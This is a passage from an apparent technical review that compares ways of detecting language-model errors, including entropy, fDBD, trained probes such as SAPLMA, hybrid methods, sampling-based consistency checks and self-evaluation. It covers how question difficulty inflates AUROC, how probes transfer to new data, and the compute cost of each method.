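Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard one. A detector gives a confidence of 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. Its AUROC is 90% over all 20 answers but 50% for either question alone, because all ten answers to a question get the same score.

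Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two effects with a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different questions)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind, and the detector can do no better than chance on them. It orders 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the total is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 98.8% = 90%.

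If a study uses one answer per question, λ is zero. Liu and colleagues' main tests use this design, so each pair of answers behind their AUROCs comes from two different questions. These results cannot show whether fDBD detects faulty answers or only difficult questions.

Zhou and colleagues' repeated answers allow performance to be measured both overall and within a question. Even in their data, about 99% of the pairs involve different questions, so the overall AUROC barely reflects performance within a question. The figures are percentages averaged over the three datasets.

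| Model | Entropy, all pairs | Entropy, same question | Logit gap, all pairs | Logit gap, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 73.6 | 48.2 | 86.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.7 | 50.9 | 84.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.3 | 62.2 | 83.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.8 | 42.2 | 76.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 52.6 |
| Average | 70.7 | 50.9 | 79.9 | 58.3 |

On average, entropy performs about as well as guessing when both answers are to the same question. The logit gap is still somewhat informative for three of the models, but provides almost no information for Gemma 4 26B or GPT-OSS 20B.

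The two kinds of information also appear at different points in the response. The first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank questions by difficulty almost as well as the full response, but short openings were nearly useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Tokens near the end were better for that. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the final answer, the average within-question AUROC rose to 63.3%.

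Some of a detector's ability to rank questions comes from questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average confidence. For the logit gap, this chance was 74.0% on all questions and 66.6% on questions the model got right at least once and wrong at least once.

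### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how well a detector could do using only the difficulty of each problem. He used 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 math problems, and scored each solution by the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other solution. This crude score ignores the text of both the problem and the solution, yet its AUROC was 87.3%. Difficulty alone can therefore produce a higher AUROC than any that Liu and colleagues report, although the score isn't usable as a detector because it requires knowing which of the other solutions are right.

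A more practical measure of difficulty also did well. Bulut used a problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts such as its length, and which model was answering to predict whether two small models would solve it, with an AUROC of 83%. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the response raised the AUROC to 85%, but with only 17 test problems, the confidence interval for the gain ran from −5 to +17 points. A question-only comparison like this would have shown how much NCI and fDBD add to what a user could learn from the question.

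The same problem can affect trained detectors. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the hidden states after four tokens of reasoning. The probe scored 84.9% across problems but 49.6% when comparing solutions to the same problem.

A score that mostly tracks a problem's difficulty is useful for some purposes. For example, a teacher with one chatbot answer to each of 200 problems could use it to send the answers to the hardest problems for review, which is a sensible use of limited time. But the score cannot reliably pick the better of two answers to the same problem, and it will tend to miss a careless slip on an easy one. It will also be less accurate if all the problems are about equally hard.

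### Evidence of a signal within the same question

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that is more favourable to entropy. Their method uses jumps in entropy to decide where a model should go back and rewrite part of its solution. To check that entropy is related to mistakes, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of the 500 MATH500 problems 20 times at a temperature of 1.

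Mean entropy had an AUROC of 74.6% over all the answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.1% to 76.0%. It did better than the largest jump between neighbouring tokens, at 72.4%, and the highest entropy of any token, at 67.7%. These figures pool answers to different problems, so differences in problem difficulty could account for part of the scores.

Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. The model gave both on 463 problems, and on 88% of these the wrong answers had higher entropy on average. The median increase was 84%. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this result.

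The 88%, however, compares the average entropy of all the wrong answers with that of all the right ones, so it is not an AUROC, which compares individual answers. Averaging removes much of the variation between answers. Suppose a single wrong answer had higher entropy than a single right one in 70% of pairs. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average of five wrong answers would be higher than the average of five right ones about 88% of the time. A detector that scores only one answer gets no benefit from this averaging, so its signal is weaker.

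The temperature may also have made the mistakes easier to detect. In a separate test, the same model solved 48% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 67% at 0.25, so random draws of unlikely tokens probably caused many of the errors. Such a draw can leave the model uncertain about how to continue, which raises entropy for the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding never makes this kind of error, so the result may not carry over to the greedy answers in Liu and colleagues' main tests.

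Other reports of a link between entropy and mistakes are harder to interpret. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy falls more sharply during correct solutions to AIME problems than during incorrect ones. Apart from a single example, their curves average over solutions to different problems, so the falls may be sharper because more of the correct solutions are to easier problems.

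Liu and colleagues' temperature tests on CSQA already produced 20 answers to every question. Researchers could use these answers, without running a new experiment, to measure how often fDBD gives a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right answer to the same question.

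## Do trained detectors do better?

Trained detectors, or probes, use labelled answers to learn which patterns in a model's signals go with mistakes. They usually beat perplexity on questions like those they were trained on. On other questions they lose much of their accuracy, and some do no better than guessing.

### How a probe learns

SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a standard example. As recent benchmarks implement it, training takes four steps:

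1. The language model answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions.
2. A person, a program or another language model marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The software records the hidden state at one chosen layer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
4. A small neural network learns to predict the mark from that average.

In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the network reads the last layer and has two hidden layers of its own, with 256 and 128 units. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the network has about a million weights to learn. Its output r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training lowers the average of this penalty over the labelled answers:

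penalty = −log r if the answer is wrong, or −log(1 − r) if it is right

An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is wrong but 2.30 if it is right, so the network learns to give confident outputs only where the labels support them.

After training, SAPLMA can score a new answer from a single generation. Each language model needs its own probe, because the same position in the hidden state can mean different things in different models.

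MIND, another probe, is trained on pseudo-labels created by a program, so people don't have to mark answers. One way to create them is to cut off an encyclopaedia article just before a name, let the model continue, and check whether it writes the same name. MIND is sometimes called unsupervised for this reason, but it counts as a trained detector here because it still fits a classifier to labelled examples.

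### When the test questions resemble the training questions

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison of probes with perplexity. Its 17 datasets include question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use. The full tests used four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The benchmark uses 60% of each dataset's answers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, all labelled by GPT-4o-mini.

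The table shows AUROC percentages. Mathematics is the average of GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school word problems. Code is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks. In the tool-use test, the model must choose a software tool and write the command that calls it.

| Model | Mathematics, perplexity | Mathematics, SAPLMA | Code, perplexity | Code, SAPLMA | Tool use, perplexity | Tool use, SAPLMA |
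|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.6 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 73.2 | 65.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 83.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63.0 | 75.5 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 77.6 | 77.2 | 67.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 88.0 |

SAPLMA's advantage is clearest on tool use, where it leads by 8 to 20 points. It also leads by 5 to 27 points on TheoremQA. On mathematics and code, it does better with three of the four models, but not with Qwen 3 14B.

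SAPLMA and perplexity nearly tied on mathematics with Qwen 3 14B, but perplexity led on GSM8K by 73.7% to 60.1%, and SAPLMA led on SVAMP by 94.2% to 81.5%. Some of this variation is probably chance. With the smallest model, the SVAMP test set had only 140 answers, which gave SAPLMA a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 82%.

The code results are even less certain. With the same model, HumanEval left 33 answers for testing, and the intervals were 56% to 94% for SAPLMA and 30% to 77% for perplexity.

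The overall pattern is more reliable than any one of these figures. SAPLMA beat perplexity in 55 of the 68 combinations of model and dataset, and its average over the 17 datasets was 5 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. In a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, SAPLMA averaged 75.7% and perplexity 71.8% over seven datasets, none of them mathematics.

MIND did about as well as SAPLMA. On mathematics, it scored between 73.6% and 84.1% and beat perplexity with all four models. However, Li and colleagues trained it on the same GPT-4o-mini labels as the other probes, because its original method of making pseudo-labels did not suit so many kinds of task. These results therefore do not show how well MIND works without labelled answers.

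Trained detectors don't always do better. ICR Probe, which learns from attention and from changes in the hidden state between layers, had an overall average of about 59% to 61% across the four models, compared with 65% to 73% for perplexity.

The benchmark may also understate what training-free scores can do, since perplexity is the only one it includes that doesn't need another answer or an extra question. Other training-free scores sometimes do much better. In a later study with Llama 3.1 8B, sequence probability had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.58 on SciQ's short science questions, compared with 0.20 for perplexity.

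### How many labelled answers a probe needs

To measure the computing resources the detectors use, Li and colleagues also ran them on at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The ranking reversed in this test, in which the probes would have had about 60 answers to learn from under the usual split.

| Detector | Average AUROC, full data (%) | Average AUROC, up to 100 answers per dataset (%) |
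|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| SAPLMA | 72.5 | 58.3 |

Perplexity doesn't use the training data, so its 10-point rise must come from the choice of test answers. Changes this large are unsurprising with about 20 test answers per dataset. The size of SAPLMA's fall is just as uncertain, but it makes sense that a network with so many weights would learn little from 60 examples.

More training data helps, but the gains shrink. In a separate study, quadrupling SAPLMA's training set from 1,800 to 7,200 answers raised its prediction-rejection ratio only from 0.59 to 0.62 on test questions from the same datasets.

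### Why these splits favour trained detectors

In OpenHalDet, a probe is trained and tested on examples from the same dataset, so the topics, question format and prompt instructions are similar in both. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also labels both sets, so the probe can learn the judge's tendencies. If the judge tends to reject answers with a certain phrasing, a probe that learns to flag that phrasing gains measured accuracy without detecting any more mistakes.

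The probe can also learn which questions are hard. The benchmark has only one answer per question, so it can't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from this. Perplexity also gains some accuracy from differences in question difficulty, but a probe can use thousands of numbers to learn what hard questions look like in a particular dataset.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a clear example of such a shortcut in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied material, in which people marked the hallucinations. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing text from a structured data record. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 86% of the texts written from records contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers to questions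 and 46% of the summaries.

The researchers then made a detector that flags every text written from a record and nothing else. It had an AUROC of 71.2%, slightly above the 70.4% that earlier work reported for SAPLMA. A linear probe could identify the record-writing task perfectly from the hidden states, so a trained detector could easily use the same shortcut.

When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA themselves, it scored 74.9% on the whole collection but only 57.0%, 54.8% and 59.6% within the three tasks, so most of its apparent skill came from telling the tasks apart.

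RAGTruth is also one of the 17 datasets in OpenHalDet, and SAPLMA beat perplexity on it with every model. If OpenHalDet's version mixes tasks in the same way, some of that lead may come from the same shortcut. The shortcut is less of a concern for GSM8K, whose problems all have the same form.

### What happens when the data change

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to see how well they work on unfamiliar data. Their benchmark, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions the same and changes the training data. Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples.

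Three of the test sets, SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (conversations about a passage), require answers averaging about two words. The other three, PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and two collections of news articles to summarise, require answers averaging about 37 words.

The researchers mostly used AlignScore, a program that scores from 0 to 1 how well each answer agrees with the reference, instead of marking answers right or wrong. They then calculated the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

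| Training data | Short answers, SAPLMA (middle layer) | Short answers, SAPLMA (last layer) | Long answers, SAPLMA (middle layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
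| *Sequence probability, no training* | *0.57* | *0.57* | *−0.01* |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats sequence probability only when it was trained on the same dataset, and then only by a small margin. With Gemma 2 9B, the other model in the main tests, sequence probability scored higher even in that case, at 0.64 against 0.58 for the probe. Training SAPLMA on 1,800 labelled short answers may therefore bring little or no improvement over sequence probability.

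Sequence probability is a strong competitor here partly because the answers are short. On the long answers, it was no better than chance with Llama and slightly worse than chance with Gemma. The probe found a useful signal in familiar long answers, which shows that hidden states can contain information that an answer's total probability does not, but most of that benefit disappeared when the training data changed.

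The settings don't fall neatly in order from most to least similar to the test data. For the short-answer tests, the only dataset from the same task was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and training on it gave a worse result than training only on summaries. Stacey and colleagues point out that their settings also differ in subject, difficulty, answer length and variety, so the results do not show which of these matters most.

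The choice of which language model layer to probe mattered much more than the design of the probe's own network, where adding or removing layers made little difference. Last-layer probes did nearly as well as middle-layer ones on familiar short answers, but did worse than chance in two of the four other settings. OpenHalDet uses the last layer for SAPLMA, so its version of the probe may be especially sensitive to new data. Averaging over all the answer's tokens also transferred better than using only the last token.

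The exact figures vary between training runs. Over five training runs on SciQ, the middle-layer probe trained on a different task averaged 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The single run in the main results gave 0.35. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar data is well beyond this variation, but small differences between unfamiliar settings may not be meaningful.

Dubanowska and colleagues had found an even larger drop a year earlier, when they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages. A simple logistic regression on hidden states fell from 79.5% to 51.4%, and SAPLMA fell from 74.9% to 55.2%. The probes may have relied heavily on recognising the three RAGTruth tasks, which would not help on SQuAD.

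The same study reports results for ReDeEP, an untrained score that combines attention with a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge changes its output. ReDeEP's settings need tuning. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied documents, it scored 62.2% with settings chosen for Dolly but 50.1% with settings chosen for RAGTruth. An untrained score can therefore lose accuracy on new data even when it has only a few settings to adjust.

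### Do the labels make transfer look worse?

Part of the fall that ProbeDrift reports depends on how it measured correctness. With the same probes but GPT-5 judging the short answers, SAPLMA scored 0.68 on familiar data and between 0.31 and 0.55 on other data, where it had scored between 0.26 and 0.46 with AlignScore. The GPT-5 results don't include sequence probability, so they don't show whether it or SAPLMA would have scored higher.

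The choice of labeller matters more for long answers. On PubMedQA, Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to label both the training and the test answers. The probe scored 0.69 after training on the same dataset, 0.31 after training on nine other datasets, and 0.46 after training on summaries. With AlignScore as the label for both, it scored 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19 respectively. When the probe trained on PubMedQA with GPT-5's labels was tested against AlignScore, it scored −0.08.

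The two kinds of label evidently measure different things. In a small check on one set of news summaries, a human reader's preferences agreed somewhat more with GPT-5's than with AlignScore's, although the uncertainty was large. The poor transfer on long answers may therefore be due to unreliable labels as well as weak probes. The PubMedQA result is encouraging for probes, but it comes from one dataset and one language model.

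### Why a probe loses its signal

Stacey and colleagues propose that the relationship between hidden states and correctness changes from one dataset to another. They reject the alternative explanation, that the hidden states contain no information about whether an unfamiliar answer is correct, because a new linear probe trained on the unfamiliar dataset can still do well there.

To illustrate this, they compressed the hidden states to two dimensions, chosen to predict correctness as well as possible on the training data. On SciQ, the predictions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.52 after training on SciQ itself, 0.46 after training on nine other datasets, and 0.25 after training on summaries. On PubMedQA, the correlation fell from 0.35 to slightly below zero with either of these other training sets.

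Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a more specific account. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from three datasets. They then averaged the hidden states for each group and took the difference:

δ = average state for wrong answers − average state for right answers

Projecting a hidden state onto δ gives a single risk score, which had an average AUROC of 83.4%. A logistic regression using the whole hidden state reached 95.2%, and a more flexible neural network did no better. Much of the signal therefore lies along one direction, and a simple linear classifier can recover nearly all the rest.

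The paper's most striking result is weaker evidence of a simple signal than it seems. Removing δ from the hidden states lowered the AUROC of a logistic regression to 49.9%, or chance. But removing δ makes the average states of the two groups identical, which leaves a logistic regression no signal to learn. The AUROC would fall to chance even if the signal were spread over a thousand directions, because δ is the sum of the differences along all of them. The 83.4% result is better evidence that the signal is simple.

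The direction also varies between datasets. The cosine between one dataset's δ and another's was about 0.12, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. A rough calculation shows how much this could hurt detection. Suppose right and wrong answers are 1.4 standard deviations apart along the correct direction, which gives an AUROC of about 84%. If the spread is the same in every direction, the separation along the other dataset's direction would be only 0.12 × 1.4 = 0.17 standard deviations. A detector using that direction would have an AUROC of about 55%, close to what SAPLMA scored when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

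Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, such as those caused by missing knowledge or those that depart from a supplied text. Differences in style and format could also change the direction, and the cosine alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

All of these measurements used supplied answers, which the models read but did not write. In a small test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from supplied answers to answers the model wrote itself. The AUROC was 47.7%, compared with 94.3% for the best probe on supplied answers. High scores on supplied answers, including those in this paper, are therefore poor evidence that a probe will catch a model's own mistakes.

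### The case for training

Several studies report that probes transfer well. Stacey and colleagues list 13 earlier studies that tested probes on new data. In seven of them, the proposed probe did better on average than every method it was compared with. However, four of those seven did not compare their probe with a strong score based on token probabilities, the kind of method that did best on short answers in ProbeDrift.

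Stacey and colleagues retested several of these probes in ProbeDrift. With Llama, none came close to sequence probability on short answers when the data changed substantially. The retests were not entirely fair, because Uhead was designed to check individual claims and another probe to flag the names of people, places and other entities, but ProbeDrift used both to score whole answers. The evidence is therefore stronger against using such probes as general-purpose detectors than against using them for their original purpose.

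A trained detector may transfer better if it learns from a few simple scores instead of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. WEPR, which has 31 weights, kept more than half of its average lead over the untrained version when it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on WebQuestions, although both datasets contain short factual questions.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) provides broader evidence for this approach. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled answers to weight and combine many uncertainty scores, such as token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and the model's own judgement of its answer. They tested it on two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models, which extends the evidence to commercial models, though not to current ones.

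The combined detectors, or ensembles, had a higher AUROC than the best individual score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached about 90% with both Gemini models on the mathematics dataset OpenR1-Math. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the best ensemble for Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 85%, compared with 86% for the best individual score.

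The researchers also trained ensembles on one dataset (e.g. OpenR1-Math) and tested them on another in the same field (e.g. BigMath). The ensembles beat the best individual score in 23 of 28 such tests, and in 13 they did as well as an ensemble trained on the target dataset. This is the best evidence here that the benefits of training can carry over to a new dataset in mathematics.

Chauhan and colleagues never tested an ensemble on a kind of task it wasn't trained on, and many of ProbeDrift's probes failed in that setting. Most of the benefit came from scores that require ten additional answers to each question, and ensembles that used only the token probabilities from a single answer gained little.

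### Combining a probe with an untrained score

Since probes do well on familiar data and sequence probability transfers better on short answers, several hybrid methods combine the two. The simplest adds sequence probability to the inputs of a trained detector. Another family, called HUQ, uses sequence probability for familiar answers and mixes in a trained score for unfamiliar ones. ProbeDrift's results suggest doing the opposite, and HUQ did poorly when the data changed a lot. But one version, trained on nine other datasets, scored 0.59 on short answers with Llama, slightly above sequence probability's 0.57.

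Stacey and colleagues designed an alternative, Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), that relies less on the probe as answers become less familiar:

1. Measure how far the answer's hidden state is from the training data. The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the training data vary in each direction.
2. Convert the distance to a rank R between 0 and 1. An R of 0.2 means that the answer is farther out than about 20% of the training examples.
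3. Convert the SAPLMA score and the sequence probability to ranks as well, so that they share a scale.
4. Give sequence probability a weight of R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and give SAPLMA the rest.

An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. Once R reaches 0.5, the probe has no influence. Roughly half the training examples have an R of at least 0.5, so even on familiar data many answers get their score from sequence probability alone.

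On short answers similar to its training data, HBO scored 0.66 with Llama, compared with 0.63 for SAPLMA and 0.57 for sequence probability. When trained on nine other datasets, it scored 0.61. In the three remaining settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. HBO therefore avoids most of the harm that a badly matched probe can do, but it does not improve on sequence probability, which needs no training, when the test data differ greatly from the training data.

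With Gemma, HBO scored 0.61 after training on the nine other datasets, slightly below sequence probability at 0.64. HBO also fails on long answers because it falls back on sequence probability, which is no better than chance on them. On familiar long answers with Llama, mixing in sequence probability lowered the score from SAPLMA's 0.32 to 0.20.

HBO is also harder to use on a single answer because it converts scores to ranks, which requires other answers to rank against. Stacey and colleagues assume that the whole test set is available, but a user could instead compare each new answer with a stored collection of earlier ones.

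### Where this leaves NCI and fDBD

Neither OpenHalDet nor ProbeDrift includes NCI or fDBD, and the 2026 study that adapted these two methods to language models did not include a trained detector. Comparing results from separate studies gives only a rough idea of how the two would rank against trained detectors.

Both that study and OpenHalDet tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, and perplexity had similar AUROCs of 69.6% and 68.5%, respectively. In the first study, fDBD beat perplexity by about 7 points. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA beat it by 13 points and MIND by 10. This suggests that fDBD gains about half as much as SAPLMA from training on similar problems, though the two studies used different prompts, test questions and labels.

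On CSQA, by contrast, fDBD beat perplexity by 6 points, while MIND beat it by only 2 and SAPLMA was nearly 2 points behind it. This comparison is even looser, because OpenHalDet prompts models to give only the letter of the chosen option, whereas the tests of fDBD prompted them to write out their reasoning.

ProbeDrift does not answer this question for reasoning tasks, because its test sets include no mathematics and no problems that require a worked solution. A probe trained on GSM8K might still outperform training-free detectors on other school word problems but not on competition problems. fDBD has no learned weights to become outdated, but its accuracy also varied widely between models and datasets, so avoiding training does not by itself make a detector reliable on new data.

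## What is lost by not asking the model again?

NCI, fDBD and perplexity need only the answer the model has already written. Running the model again can also provide further answers to the same question, or the model's assessment of its own answer. Both take more computation, and on reasoning tasks neither is consistently more accurate.

### Comparing several answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". A program then asks the same question five more times with random sampling and gets "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

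Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of these samples vary:

1. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the samples.
2. Samples that imply each other go into the same group. Here the groups have three, one and one members.
3. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 1.37 bits.

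The score would be 0 if all five samples agreed and 2.32 bits if all five differed. The version that Li and colleagues tested uses only the samples, so the score is the same whether the model first answered "Sydney" or "Canberra". It measures how much the model's answers to the question vary, and it can't identify the better of two answers.

SelfCheckGPT does use the original answer. Its NLI version works as follows:

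1. Split the original answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence, estimate the probability that each sample contradicts it.
3. Average these probabilities over the samples.
4. Take the highest average of any sentence as the risk score.

If the NLI model gives a contradiction probability of 0.9 when the cities differ and 0 when they match, "Sydney" scores 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72. "Canberra" would have scored 0.36. Another version measures how similar two texts are, using BERTScore, instead of checking for contradictions.

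### Asking the model to mark its own answer

P(True) uses self-evaluation. Its risk score is 1 minus the probability that the model calls its own answer correct. If that probability is 30% for the answer "Sydney", the risk is 0.7.

The prompt seems to matter a great deal. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 51.0% for P(True), while Li and colleagues measured 71.9% for a similar method. Li and colleagues told the model to act as a strict teacher and put its verdict at the end of its reply. These replies averaged 68 tokens in a timing test, so the model had some room to check the work before giving its verdict. That could explain the gap, although the two studies also used different prompts for the original answers and different labels.

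Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works less well than self-evaluation. For the same model, it averaged 58.0% over the benchmark's 17 datasets, while self-evaluation averaged 67.2%.

### Do different solutions confuse the comparison?

Liu and colleagues argue that sampling works poorly for reasoning because a problem can have many valid solutions. Suppose an $80 coat is 25% off. One solution subtracts the $20 discount, while another multiplies 80 by 0.75. Both reach $60, but an NLI model may not classify them as implying each other. Five correct solutions could then fall into five separate groups, which would give the highest possible semantic entropy.

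Their results fit this argument only in part. The figures are AUROC percentages, with fDBD using all alternatives.

| Method | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 62.9 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
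| fDBD | 68.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |

fDBD has the highest AUROC in every column, but on GSM8K it leads SelfCheckGPT by only about 1 point. Its largest lead over the best sampling method, 11 points, is on CSQA with Qwen. If varied solutions were the main problem, sampling should do worst on GSM8K, where answers take several steps of arithmetic. CSQA answers need only a sentence or two of explanation.

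These tests used only three samples, at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves little to compare. If each sample counts equally, semantic entropy can take only three values: 0, 0.92 and 1.58 bits. Liu and colleagues therefore tried more samples for SelfCheckGPT on AQuA with Llama, but its AUROC barely changed. It was 66.0% with three samples, 65.5% with five and 66.5% with ten, still far below fDBD's 75.8%. Extra samples might help semantic entropy more, because it could then take more values, but they did not test that.

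A simpler remedy is to compare only the final answers. All three datasets ask for a letter or a number, and the researchers already had a program to extract it for marking. The same program could count how many samples reach the original solution's answer. The two coat solutions would then match exactly. If the original solution ended at $20 and four of five samples ended at $60, the disagreement would be obvious.

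Liu and colleagues did not include this comparison. Their results therefore count against comparing whole solutions but don't show that sampling itself is unsuited to reasoning. Matching final answers wouldn't help with proofs or essays, which have no short answer to extract. It would also mislead when the model usually makes the same mistake, because correct solutions would then be in the minority.

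### Sampling and self-evaluation on more tasks

OpenHalDet tests the sampling methods under more favorable conditions, with five samples at a temperature of 1. The table shows its AUROC percentages for mathematics, averaged over GSM8K and SVAMP.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 66.6 | 78.3 | 63.0 | 77.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 75.8 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
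| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 76.6 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore | 67.5 | 73.4 | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 68.8 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 82.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 51.6 | 50.9 | 58.3 | 61.6 |

Self-evaluation beats perplexity with all four models, by 14 points with Qwen 3 8B. This agrees with the earlier finding that P(True) did better than token-probability scores on hard mathematics. The average for the 14-billion-parameter model is less convincing, however, because it combines 99.9% on SVAMP with 64.0% on GSM8K, where perplexity reached 73.7%.

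SelfCheckGPT-NLI beat perplexity with three of the four models but trailed it by 16 points with the fourth. With Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 81.0%, while semantic entropy scored 50.9% using the same five samples. The samples contained useful information that semantic entropy lost when it grouped and weighted them.

Based on Liu and colleagues' argument, differences in wording could cause this loss, but so could the weighting. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its probability instead of equally. If they use the probability of the whole text, one solution can easily receive almost all the weight. For example, two solutions with log-probabilities of −20 and −25 would have weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. Even if the two disagreed completely, their semantic entropy would be only 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit under equal weights.

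SelfCheckGPT-NLI also performs poorly on harder problems. On TheoremQA it scored between 50% and 56% with all four models, while the BERTScore version reached 59% to 74% on the same samples. The NLI version uses the highest score of any sentence, so a longer solution has more chances of producing a false contradiction. Its NLI model also takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so it can miss the end of a long sample, where the final answer usually is.

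Sampling brought little benefit on average across all 17 datasets. With Llama 3.2 3B, the best multi-sample method averaged 69.3% and perplexity 66.4%. With the other three models, perplexity averaged higher than every multi-sample method. Self-evaluation averaged higher than perplexity with three of the four models, though its lead with Llama 3.2 3B was under 1 point.

The benchmark can also make weak scores look better than they would in practice. It uses the test labels to decide whether a high or low score indicates risk, so no AUROC can fall below 50%. A user without labels would have to choose the direction in advance and might choose wrongly.

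### What the extra answers cost

The table shows average costs from the timing test that Li and colleagues ran with Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Extra replies per question | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 173.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 5 | 224 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 |

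Most of the added time goes to generating the extra text. Lexical similarity, which needs no NLI model, still took 435 seconds. The benchmark lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, another method that needs five samples, but that figure can't include the time to generate them.

SelfCheckGPT took 98 times as long as perplexity, but a user would notice a smaller difference, because the figures appear to leave out the time needed to generate the original answer. If that answer takes as long as one sample, 100 answers take about 87 seconds. Adding detection brings the total to about 91 seconds with perplexity, 261 with self-evaluation and 528 with SelfCheckGPT. By this estimate, the whole process takes about six times as long with SelfCheckGPT as with perplexity, and about three times as long with self-evaluation.

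Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE reduces computing time by 51%, which implies a smaller difference. The multi-sample methods in their tests generate five outputs, so generating only one might save about 80%. The saving could be smaller than that because the five outputs share the same question and can be produced together, and HIDE's own steps also take time. These tests used short-answer questions, so they provide little evidence about the saving on long solutions.

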